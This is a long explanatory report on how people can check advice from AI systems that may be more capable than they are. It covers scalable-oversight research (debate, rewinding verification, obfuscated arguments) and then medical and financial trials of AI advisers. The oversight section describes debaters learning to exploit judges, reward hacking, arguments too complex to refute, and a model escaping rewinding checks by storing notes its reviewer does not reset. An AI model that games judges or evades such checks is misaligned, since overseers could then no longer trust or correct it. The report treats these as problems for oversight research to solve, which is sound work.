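In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often an AI judge picks the right side in a debate when the debaters are more capable than the judge. They measured ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91 percent of the points. When the debaters are rated 400 points above the judge, they estimate that the judge picks the right side 51.7 percent of the time. The estimate comes from curves fitted to models that are now old, but it gives little reason to expect a judge far weaker than the debaters to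 do much better than chance.

#### Cooperation instead of debate

A weak judge may do better if the advisers try to settle their disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which two AI advisers answer expert-level questions and look for the point their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, for up to five rounds, before a weaker AI judge decides. The tests included only questions on which exactly one adviser was right at the start.

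| Source of the final answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6 percent |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2 percent |
| Judge after two separate opinions | 57.0 percent |
| Judge after the advisers cooperated | 62.1 percent |
| The better adviser alone | 64.6 percent |

Cooperation beat debate, but simply following the better adviser would have worked slightly better. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also contributed very little, accepting the advisers' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. The advisers nearly always ended up agreeing, so most of the remaining errors were cases in which the adviser with the right answer had given it up. Jiang and colleagues call these cases "agreement traps".

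#### Debate as a training method

Developers can also use debate to train AI systems, by rewarding the debater that convinces the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, a second criticises it, the first replies and a judge rules. Carro and colleagues describe their study as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly), compared with ordinary training on an AI judge's feedback. They also cite work by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which debaters got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

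Mistakes by the judge can do disproportionate damage in training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues' (2026) *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* studies debaters who must work out from the verdicts alone what the judge counts as correct. It proves that on some problems a learner needs at most *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but *k* wrong verdicts cause a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. A learner that sees the correct answers makes far fewer extra mistakes, roughly in proportion to *k*. The paper also identifies problems that debaters can learn by cooperating but never by opposing each other. The work is purely theoretical, but it agrees with Jiang and colleagues' experiment that opposition is not always the best way to use a limited judge.

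### Checking without an honest debater

Debate assumes that at least one of the two systems argues for the truth. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, remove this assumption by using something a reviewer can do to an AI model but not to a human witness, which is to restore it to an earlier state. The method is for long computations that rely on many outside answers, such as human judgements about single documents. In simplified form:

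1. The model carries out the computation and records every outside answer it relied on.
2. The reviewer saves the model's state.
3. The reviewer asks for one entry in the record, restores the saved state, and asks for another.
4. The reviewer compares a random sample of the entries with the real outside answers.

The model has no memory of the other questions, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit them. It must also encode its working so that an error in the calculation affects many entries, which makes random checks effective in the same way as in Freivalds' test.

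The method works only if changing a small share of the outside answers would not change the result. If that share is 1 percent, more than 1 percent of the answers must be false for the result to be wrong, and 299 random checks will find at least one false answer with 95 percent probability, however long the computation is. In a test with an image classifier in place of human judges, the reviewing program needed about 76 outside answers, even for a computation that used 67 million. The method might suit a conclusion drawn from thousands of medical scans, but not a prescription that depends on one allergy entry or the schedule with a single flaw. It also fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the reviewer does not reset.

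### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An AI system in a debate can break a question into so many difficult steps that its opponent cannot locate the mistake, even when there is clearly one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It defeats ordinary debate because the honest debater must identify a particular flaw to win. Such arguments can arise without any intent to mislead, and they arose naturally in debate experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

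Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by giving two systems different tasks. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives only a probability that each is true. The prover must then choose a probability it considers wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and defend that view in the next round. If neither system can locate the flaw, the prover cannot show that the estimator's doubts are unreasonable, so the estimator wins. The researchers proved that an honest estimator can do this with about as much computation as a dishonest prover.

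Some correct arguments also lose, because an argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts do not greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent claims all being true. If each claim has a probability of 99.9 percent, the conclusion has a probability of 90 percent, but at 99 percent each it has only 37 percent. Few judges could tell a 99.9 percent claim from a 99 percent one. An adviser could still win by finding a more stable argument, if one exists, such as one with several separate lines of evidence.

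The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error, which three of the authors found and corrected in the July 2026 version. Nobody has yet shown that the method works with real AI systems and human judges, who may not be able to assess the probabilities even at the last step. The method does offer reviewers a sensible rule, which is to treat as unproven any argument too complicated for anyone to test, even if nobody can refute it.

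### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A second AI model helps only with errors that it does not share. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 2 cases out of 100, and a checker catches 90 percent of its errors. That leaves one undetected error in 500 cases. But if half of the adviser's errors come from faulty data that the checker also learned from, the checker will miss all of those, and more than one error in 100 cases will go undetected. Adding more checkers with the same training cannot bring the rate below one in 100.

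Disagreement between models can be a useful sign that an answer is wrong. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how improbable one language model's answer was according to a second model. On a test of general knowledge, this measure was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 73 percent of the time, on average across pairs of models. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer only 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The method takes little computation because the second model only has to process the answer. It also worked between models of similar size from different developers, which suggests that a checker's independence can matter more than its ability. However, all the models were small, and on trivia questions the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better signal.

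Agreement between advisers is much weaker evidence than disagreement. Jiang and colleagues kept only questions on which the advisers disagreed at first, so their experiment cannot show how often both would have started with the same wrong answer. Carro and colleagues found that discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven different AI judges from 58.3 to 64.3 percent but did not help panels of copies of one model. In those single-model panels, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one.

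A hospital that uses one AI model to check another should choose a checker from a different developer, ideally one trained on different data. Even then, both models may have learned the same mistakes from the same medical literature. Proof assistants and measurements of patient outcomes avoid this problem because neither relies on training data.

### Which claims are easiest to check

These differences suggest a rough ranking of claims, from the easiest to check to the hardest.

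| Kind of evidence | How to check it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Software verifies every step. | The formal statement may not mean what people intended. |
| Executable test | Someone runs the program or repeats a calculation. | The test may not cover the case that fails. |
| Repeated outcome | Someone counts successes and failures over many cases. | Rare errors stay hidden, and conditions may change. |
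| Expert judgement | A specialist weighs the arguments. | The expert may miss the flaw or share the error. |

A formal proof comes first because checking it takes little computation, covers everything in the formal statement and does not depend on how clever the prover was. Tests vary in strength. Freivalds' test has a known upper limit on the probability of accepting any incorrect matrix product, whereas a program that passes 1,000 ordinary tests may fail on the next input.

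Repeated outcomes come third because people need many of them, and each has to show clearly whether the advice was right. If 299 independent cases pass without an error, an error rate above 1 percent is unlikely, by the same arithmetic as in the rewinding method. Expert judgement comes last because it depends most on the reviewer's ability, so it weakens most when the adviser is far more capable than the reviewer.

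The order is not strict, since a large clinical trial is better evidence than a careless software test. Most recommendations also combine several kinds of claim. Software can test whether a recommended dose is within safe limits, and records of earlier patients can show how often the drug works, but deciding whether it suits a particular patient still takes judgement. Assessing the forecast behind a pension fund's trade also takes judgement, until enough similar forecasts can be compared with actual results.

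## Health care: measured gains and slow outcomes

The quickest way to test a medical adviser is to give it cases whose diagnosis is already known, and AI systems have beaten doctors by wide margins in these tests. It takes longer to let the system advise clinicians at work and count how many of their patients recover. Such tests are rarer, and their results are more modest.

### Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator

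Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe the test behind the results that Suleyman cited. Microsoft gave its diagnostic system 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which picks cases that are difficult and instructive. Most earlier tests supplied all the facts at once. In this one, the doctor or AI system had to ask for them:

1. The diagnostician reads two or three sentences about the patient.
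2. The diagnostician asks questions or orders tests, as often as necessary.
3. A "gatekeeper", a language model with the full case file, reveals only what the diagnostician asked for. If the file lacks a result, the gatekeeper invents a plausible one.
4. The diagnostician commits to a single diagnosis.
5. Another language model compares it with the published diagnosis and accepts it if the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

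Microsoft's "orchestrator" has one language model play five members of a medical panel. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the orchestrator, OpenAI's o3 model pursued a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong after $3,431 of tests. With the orchestrator, the panel started with a question about hand sanitiser, which the patient admitted drinking, and the total cost was $795.

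The 21 doctors in the study diagnosed 19.9 percent of cases correctly, at an average cost of $2,963. The orchestrator with o3 reached 79.9 percent for about $2,400, or 85.5 percent for $7,184. But o3 alone reached 78.6 percent for $7,850, so most of the lead over the doctors came from the underlying model, and the orchestrator mainly reduced the cost of diagnosis.

The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage because they were all generalists, who would normally send such patients to specialists. The researchers also barred them from using search engines and other outside sources because the published answers were online. Nori and colleagues ask whether a system with knowledge of every specialty should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team.

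The study could not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal in ordinary practice, because none of its patients was healthy or had a harmless condition. If a disease affects one patient in 1,000, a system that detects 85 percent of cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other patients raises almost 60 false alarms for each case it detects.

In October 2026 the journal Science published a new version of the study, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 and this time let some of the doctors consult reference materials. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), those with references solved 36 percent of the journal cases, compared with 22 percent for doctors without them and 83 percent for the AI. The lack of reference materials therefore explains only about a quarter of the original gap.

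The researchers added 325 records of patients admitted to hospital from an emergency department. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the scores as 80.3 percent for the AI and 46.8 percent for doctors with references. These cases are closer to a hospital's daily work but still leave out many patients. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), each record had to contain an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and the researchers excluded patients who went straight to intensive care.

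Microsoft's next step is a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study will test how well the system sorts patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms, according to Lapid's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*.

### Emergency records and patient actors

The study mentioned earlier, in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed doctors on 76 real emergency cases, took place at the same Boston hospital. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) explains that the researchers graded the model's diagnoses at three points between the patient's arrival and admission. At arrival, when the least information was available, o1 led by about 12 percentage points, which is only nine patients in a sample this small. The model worked only from text, without scans or other images.

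Google designed AMIE to talk with patients. In three studies, actors played patients and consulted AMIE or a family doctor by text chat. The first study tested diagnosis, the second added skin photographs, heart traces and medical documents, and the third tested treatment plans over several visits. AMIE scored higher than the doctors in all three. However, the doctors weren't used to consulting by text chat, and it prevented them from examining patients or noticing how they looked and sounded.

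Wei Xing, of the University of Sheffield, made a more serious criticism of the third study to Science Media Centre Spain. In an earlier study with real patients, doctors wrote more practical and cost-effective plans than AMIE did. The third study used actors again and did not address that result. On one of its tests, general-purpose models without medical training also scored about as well as AMIE, which suggests that AMIE's ability owes much to general progress in AI.

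A system called MIRA worked through old hospital records on its own, ordering tests and then making a diagnosis. The records covered 574 emergency patients with eight conditions, and ten doctors diagnosed 311 of the same cases. MIRA was right more often than the doctors, but Xing points out that most of its lead came from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis and pancreatitis. The lead was smallest for pneumonia and urinary tract infections, which are among the most common reasons for an emergency visit. MIRA also ordered about twice as many blood tests as the doctors, and the extra information could explain its higher accuracy.

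The table combines the results of the Microsoft studies with those that *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* gives for the others.

| System and task | Doctors | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, journal cases, doctors without references | 19.9 percent | 85.5 percent |
| Microsoft, journal cases, doctors with references | 36.1 percent | 83.2 percent |
| Microsoft, emergency records | 46.8 percent | 80.3 percent |
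| o1, emergency patients on arrival | 55.3 percent | 67.1 percent |
| AMIE, diagnosis by text chat | 66 percent | 78 percent |
| AMIE, text chat with images, right diagnosis in top three | 68 percent | 80 percent |
| AMIE, appropriate treatment plan at first visit | 72 percent | 95 percent |
| MIRA, emergency records | 78.1 percent | 87.8 percent |

The AI did better every time, across different models, developers and kinds of case, so a single flaw in study design is unlikely to explain its lead. The size of that lead is much less certain. It is largest on the journal cases, which are the least typical of a doctor's work.

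A high score for the final diagnosis can also hide weaknesses earlier in the process. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in which leading models usually reached the right final diagnosis but did worse at listing the diseases that might explain the symptoms. A doctor who asks for advice early needs that list, because it determines which tests to order.

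### When the AI disagrees with the answer key

All of these scores depend on a reference answer, which people usually supply. An AI that disagrees with the reference answer loses a mark even when the AI is right. This hardly matters if the AI knows much less than the experts, because it will nearly always be wrong when they disagree. But if the AI knows more than the experts, it may lose many of its marks because of their mistakes.

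Suppose each case has two possible answers. A panel of experts is right in 95 cases out of 100 and the AI in 99, and their errors are independent. They disagree in about six cases, and the AI is right in five of those. If the AI is graded against the panel's answers, all six count as errors and it scores 94 percent. A second AI that copied the panel's every mistake would score 100 percent, so a hospital that chose by score would buy the second AI even though it is right only 95 percent of the time.

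Real answer keys contain errors. Libnanews reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency cases in Microsoft's collection and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18 percent). If an uncorrected key had errors at the same rate, a perfect diagnostician would score about 82 percent on it, and differences between systems scoring above 80 percent would be weak evidence of which is better.

The grader can be wrong, as well as the answer key. In Microsoft's 2025 study, the o3 model graded a system that also ran on o3, so the two might have made the same mistakes. Nori and colleagues had doctors regrade 112 of the diagnoses. The doctors disagreed with the AI grader on five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. Shared errors therefore probably did not inflate the score by much, though this check could not reveal mistakes that the doctors also made.

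Some tests score AI systems by their agreement with experts. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes SCT-Bench, in which a system judges how a new piece of information should change the likelihood of a diagnosis. The benchmark scores each response by how a panel of experts answered. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a system has reached the experts' level, but it cannot show whether a system has surpassed them, because the highest possible score goes to the system that answers as they do.

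Researchers can reduce the problem by sending each disagreement to new experts who do not know which answer came from the AI. That would catch slips, but not errors that most of the profession shares. The better remedy is evidence that does not depend on opinion, such as a tissue sample, a bacterial culture or what later happened to the patient. Such evidence exists for many diagnoses but seldom for treatment plans, where the question is what would have been best for the patient.

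### Testing for harm

NOHARM is the test mentioned earlier, in which language models' advice could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2 percent of cases. It uses 100 requests to specialists in ten fields. The researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response to these requests and collected three expert ratings of each action's benefit or harm, for a total of 12,747.

NOHARM counts harm from omission as well as commission. An AI system can hurt a patient by recommending a dangerous drug or by failing to recommend an urgent scan. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch. A pharmacist or a safety program can block a dangerous prescription, but nobody receives an alert about a scan the system never mentioned, so the reviewer has to think of it independently.

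The 22.2 percent figure is for the worst result and describes advice that no patient received, so it is not a forecast of injuries. The ratings also come from experts, so they have the same problem as the reference answers. The problem is probably less severe here, because specialists are more likely to agree that missing a heart attack is dangerous than to agree on which of two good drugs is better.

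*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists NOHARM among nine benchmarks that measure different parts of a doctor's work. A system that answers nearly every multiple-choice question correctly can still do poorly on SCT-Bench, where new information conflicts with old. PhysicianBench requires a system to complete 100 long tasks in a simulated record system, with an average of 27 actions each, and graders check 670 intermediate steps. On this evidence, no single score could establish that a system was superhuman at medicine. The system would have to do better than doctors at gathering information, revising its opinion, carrying out the plan and avoiding harm, and a high score on one would not make up for a low score on another.

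None of the nine benchmarks measures whether patients recover, and a trial is needed to establish safety or effectiveness in real care. The same work concludes that the existing comparisons show rapidly advancing clinical reasoning but do not establish either.

### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a randomised trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, treat most patients there. The researchers assigned 52 officers to work with an AI adviser and 51 without it. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients.

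The adviser ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and was part of the clinics' record software. It automatically read the officer's notes during the consultation and showed its advice with a green, yellow or red signal, where red meant a critical concern. Officers could follow the advice, change it or ignore it.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or more advanced care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and doctors who did not know the patient's group judged each reported event.

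Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0 percent). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure with AI were 0.77 times the odds without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This result is compatible with a large reduction in the odds, no effect or a small increase.

The AI group did slightly worse before the adjustment and better after it, probably because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while another had 90 and 585. As a hypothetical example, AI might reduce the failure rate from 4 to 3 percent at a difficult clinic and from 1 to 0.75 percent at an easy one. If 60 percent of the AI group but only 30 percent of the control group attended the difficult clinic,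 the overall failure rate would be 2.1 percent with AI and 1.9 percent without it, even though AI lowered the rate at both clinics.

The officers' records improved more clearly than their patients' health. Doctors reviewed 2,000 consultations and found that, with AI, the odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times, and of a comprehensive note 1.68 times. Some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care, because the software let officers copy the adviser's suggestions into their notes. The trial found no clear difference in how officers treated high blood pressure or child malnutrition, or in whether they prescribed antibiotics correctly.

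The adviser cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. Agweyu and colleagues found no sign that the adviser caused serious harm, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

#### A thousand red alerts

The same doctors also examined 1,000 of the adviser's red alerts. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The doctors considered the officers' response justified in only 284 cases.

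The officers left at least 723 good recommendations partly or wholly unused, even if all the advice they followed fully was good. These were also the cases that the system flagged as most concerning. So the distrust of correct advice seen in experiments seems to occur in busy clinics too. Some officers may have had good reasons that their notes didn't record, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test. The panel's verdict also has the usual weakness of a reference answer.

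The trial therefore measured the effect of offering advice, and it provides less evidence about what would happen if officers followed it. Its results can be used to judge what a clinic would gain by installing the software, but not reliably how good the advice was.

### Why better decisions may not change outcomes

A better decision helps only if the patient's health depended on it. Suppose that officers treat 1,000 patients and give 100 of them the wrong treatment, which causes a failure one time in ten. Another ten patients have treatment failures that the choice of treatment doesn't affect, so the failure rate is 2.0 percent. If the adviser notices 60 of the 100 mistakes and officers correct half of those, 30 decisions improve, but this prevents only three failures and lowers the rate to 1.7 percent. Even a perfect adviser that everyone obeyed could only halve the original rate.

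These numbers are invented, but each step has a counterpart in the trial. About 60 percent of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many infections clear up with or without the right treatment. Agweyu and colleagues add that health depends on many things outside the clinic, and that two weeks may be too short for some benefits to appear. Better control of blood pressure, for instance, prevents strokes that would have happened years later.

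Two features of the trial may have hidden part of a real effect. The clinics already had regular audits and feedback, so they had less room to improve than poorer clinics would. Officers in the two groups also worked in the same buildings, so those without the adviser may have learned from colleagues who had it.

### What an outcome check costs

The trial's other difficulty was its size. If the failure rate is p₁ without the adviser and p₂ with it, a trial that has an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, needs roughly

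patients per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, this gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) ÷ 0.005², or about 10,800 patients in each group. Because the difference is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

The formula assumes that patients' outcomes are independent, but patients who see the same clinician are all affected by that clinician's strengths and weaknesses. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the result by a "design effect", which the Kenyan team assumed to be 1.5.

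| Failure rate with the adviser, if 2.0 percent without | Patients per group | With a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 percent | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| 1.5 percent | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| 1.7 percent | 31,700 | 47,500 |
| 1.8 percent | 73,100 | 109,700 |

Agweyu and colleagues planned for the effect in the first row. They expected the adviser to halve the failure rate and set a target of 9,000 patients, which allowed for some dropping out. The trial was never likely to detect an effect as small as the one in the second row. Deaths and hospital admissions are rarer still, and later simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in them.

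A larger trial also takes longer. The Kenyan clinics needed 12 weeks to enrol their patients, and at that pace the trial in the second row would take about 40 weeks to enrol. The Kenyan trial tested the May 2025 version of GPT-4o, and developers had released much better models by the time the journal accepted the results in June 2026. A hospital that insists on outcome evidence will therefore always have it for an older system than the one on sale.

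Further gains become harder to detect as advisers improve. Suppose a hospital's current system has lowered failures to 1.5 percent, and the hospital wants to know whether a new one would lower them to 1.4 percent. A trial would need about 224,000 patients in each group, even without clustering. The difference would still matter, because it would prevent one failure for every 1,000 patients.

Researchers could make such trials cheaper by enrolling only patients about whom the adviser and the clinician disagree. When they agree, the advice changes nothing, and including the patient only adds noise. Suppose they disagree about one patient in ten, and that all of the fall in the failure rate from 2.0 to 1.5 percent happens among those patients. Their failure rate might then fall from 7 to 2 percent, which a trial could detect with about 270 patients per group. Clinics would have to see some 5,300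 patients to find them, compared with 21,600 for the ordinary trial. In Kenya, for example, the software could have withheld a random half of its red alerts. An ethics committee would probably reject this for alerts that were likely to save lives, so the method suits cases in which both choices are reasonable.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Outcomes are easier to check when the AI has one narrow task and most mistakes soon become apparent as the disease progresses. Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues tested AI in breast screening in the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, the AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones.

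The team reported in The Lancet Digital Health in 2025 that screening had found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). The radiologists in the AI group had 44 percent fewer readings to do. Unlike the Kenyan alerts, the software's rating took effect without anyone having to accept it, because it determined how many radiologists would read each exam.

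Detecting more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have made the woman ill. The main outcome was therefore the number of "interval cancers", which appear between screenings and include many that the earlier screening missed. The result, published in The Lancet in 2026, was 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers achieved their aim of showing that AI-supported screening was at most 20 percent worse on this measure, but they did not show that it was better.

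Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared before the next round, and that reduction could be due to chance. Some of the other extra cancers would have appeared later, and early treatment may have saved some of those women's lives. Others might never have caused symptoms. Counting deaths would help show how many there were of each kind, but that takes many more years. The evidence for better health is weaker than the evidence for better detection, even with a narrow task, a tissue test to confirm each cancer and ten times as many participants as in Kenya.

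### The single patient

A trial compares groups of patients, but the doctor in the treatment case is treating one patient, for whom the system recommends a drug instead of an operation. If the patient takes the drug, nobody will see how that patient would have fared after the operation.

A perfect trial would not fill this gap. Suppose one shows that the drug cures 80 percent of patients and the operation 70 percent. These figures fit two very different situations:

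| Patients out of 100 | First situation | Second situation |
|---|---|---|
| Either treatment would cure them | 70 | 50 |
| Only the drug would | 10 | 30 |
| Only the operation would | 0 | 20 |
| Neither would | 20 | 0 |

In the first case, giving everyone the drug is the best possible policy. In the second case, the operation would have cured 20 patients whom the drug does not. The trial cannot distinguish the two cases because each patient received only one treatment.

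A superintelligent adviser might be able to work out from a patient's genes, scans and history which of the two treatments would succeed, and recommend the operation to exactly those 20. Each recommendation would look like a mistake to the doctor because it contradicts the best trial available, so the doctor could have good evidence for rejecting it and still be wrong.

The hospital could test the adviser's policy as a whole by randomly assigning some patients to whatever it recommends and the rest to the drug. Following the adviser could cure at most 80 percent of patients in the first situation and all of them in the second. A cure rate well above 80 percent would therefore show that the adviser can tell patients apart, even if nobody understands how.

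After such a trial, the adviser's record would give the doctor a good reason to follow a surprising recommendation, but the doctor would not know whether this patient is one of the exceptions the adviser gets wrong. The doctor can still check whether the adviser has the facts right, such as the patient's allergies and other illnesses, and whether the patients in the trial were similar to this one. The patient can say whether a higher chance of a cure is worth the side effects.

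## Finance: noisy results and markets that react

A hospital can compare thousands of patients whose doctors followed an AI adviser with thousands whose doctors did not. A pension fund has only one portfolio, and chance affects its returns far more than any single decision does. Its returns also depend on what other investors do, and they may be using the same adviser.

### Four kinds of gain

These difficulties matter more for some financial uses of AI than for others. The British government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026) names fraud detection and risk management as areas AI already improves. A bank can check a fraud detector fairly quickly, because customers soon complain about payments they never made and genuine payments the bank blocked.

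Credit assessments take longer to check, but a lender with thousands of loans eventually learns which borrowers repay. It doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To find out, it would have to lend to a random sample of them and accept the losses.

Good household advice is often simple. Someone who uses savings that earn 4 percent to pay off a £3,000 credit card debt at 20 percent is £480 a year better off, and the gain does not shrink when other people do the same. Research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that people mostly use AI to explain and compare financial products, especially for investing, debt and tax, and are less willing to use it the more autonomy it has. Tools that give only general information fall outside British financial regulation. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA's head, Nikhil Rathi, told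 a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that this boundary may eventually have to move.

Beating other investors is a different kind of gain, because it comes largely at their expense. Investors together own the whole market, so before costs their average return, weighted by what each owns, is the market's return. Suppose the market returns 6 percent, and the users of a superior AI adviser own a tenth of it and earn 8 percent. Everyone else then earns about 5.8 percent. If the users owned half the market, they could keep earning 8 percent only if everyone else earned 4 percent. If every investor used the adviser, their average return would be the market's 6 percent.

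The advantage would probably shrink long before that, as the users' own purchases drove up prices. Society still gains something from good forecasts, since accurate prices help direct money to the companies that can use it best. An adviser can also help a pension fund without beating other investors, for example by cutting fees or choosing bonds that pay out when pensions fall due.

### Tests of AI investors

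An AI model that learned from text written in 2024 may remember which companies did well in 2022, so a test on 2022 prices partly measures its memory. Researchers can avoid this by using only dates after the model's training ended, or by letting it trade in live markets. Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026), in *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, review several studies whose results conflict:

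- Chen and colleagues' StockBench (2025) used several months of prices that the models could not have seen. Most of the AI agents failed to beat an investor who simply bought shares and held them. Models that were good at answering questions about finance were not necessarily good at trading.
- In a two-month live contest across several markets, AI agents could beat buying and holding, mainly by exploiting short bursts of volatility.
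- Li and colleagues tested agents on 100 securities over two decades. The apparent advantage of AI disappeared once they corrected for biases such as leaving out companies that had failed. The agents were too cautious in rising markets and too bold in falling ones, and a simple statistical forecasting method did better.

The models in StockBench are more than a year old, and newer ones may trade better. But a good test of any new model is hard to design. A test that covers only dates after training ended will be short, so luck will dominate the result, while a test that covers many years may include some that were in the training data. Li and colleagues' result is informative despite this problem, because any training data from those years should have helped the agents.

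### How long a track record has to be

Investors often measure performance with the Sharpe ratio, which compares the reward for taking risk with the size of the risk:

S = (average annual return − return on cash) ÷ standard deviation of annual returns

The standard deviation measures how much returns vary from year to year. As a record gets longer, the random error in its average shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of years. After *T* years, an investor with a true ratio of *S* will therefore typically be S × √T standard errors above zero. A common test for skill requires two standard errors, which luck alone would produce about once in 44 tries. This gives

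years needed ≈ (2 ÷ S)²

Pension trustees should judge an adviser by comparing the fund's return with what it would have earned without the advice, rather than with the return on cash. Suppose the advice adds an average of one percentage point a year, worth about £10 million to a £1 billion fund, and the difference between the two returns has a standard deviation of four points. The ratio of the average gain to that standard deviation is 0.25, so the trustees would need 64 years of results, longer than any of them will serve, to confirm the gain at two standard errors.

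After the number of years given by the formula, a skilled adviser still has only a 50 percent chance of passing the test, because bad luck can offset skill. The third column of the table gives the time needed for an 80 percent chance. The last column applies the formula to an adviser the trustees picked as the best of 100.

| Sharpe ratio | Years needed | For an 80 percent chance of passing | If it is the best of 100 |
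|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 129 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 32 | 49 |
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Checking prices every day does not shorten the time needed to tell skill from luck, because a fund's average growth over four years depends only on its value at the start and end. Making more independent decisions does shorten it. A trading firm that makes thousands of small, unrelated bets a day might reach a return-to-risk ratio of 4 and demonstrate its skill in three months, but a pension fund makes only a few large decisions a year.

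A superintelligent adviser might also have a ratio so high that a short record would be enough to show its skill. But it would have to keep its advantage as other investors adopted it, and a long record would mostly describe older systems, as in the hospital trials.

Barbieri and colleagues' data show that five years of results can leave it unclear which investment method is better. They compared two ways of dividing money among the same 17 investments from January 2021 to June 2026. Investing equal amounts returned 22.8 percent a year, while using the fund's existing weights returned 20.7 percent. In a separate comparison of the Sharpe ratios, the difference was 0.05, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.13, so either method could be better. Both beat the American stock market's 15.8 percent, but this is weak evidence of skill at choosing investments, because the researchers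 started from a current portfolio and looked back at how it would have performed.

#### Many attempts and rare crashes

The usual test fails when someone tries many strategies and reports the best. If 100 independent strategies have no skill, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one will pass. After four years, the best of them will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.25 on average. To keep the risk of a false pass at one in 44, the trustees would have to require about 3.5 standard errors instead of two. The last column of the table uses this higher threshold.

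An AI system could try a million strategies on past prices, which would raise the requirement to about 5.5 standard errors, or 30 years of returns at an annual Sharpe ratio of 1. Trustees can make this correction only if they know how many strategies the developer tried, and the developer has little reason to mention the failures.

A bad strategy can look excellent if its losses are rare. Suppose a fund that insures other investors against crashes makes 4 percent more than cash in 19 years out of 20, and loses 80 percent in the other year. On average it does slightly worse than cash, since 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 80 = −0.2. But a ten-year record has a 60 percent chance of containing no crash. If returns in ordinary years have a standard deviation of two points, the fund will appear to have a Sharpe ratio of 2, and the formula will indicate skill after a single year.

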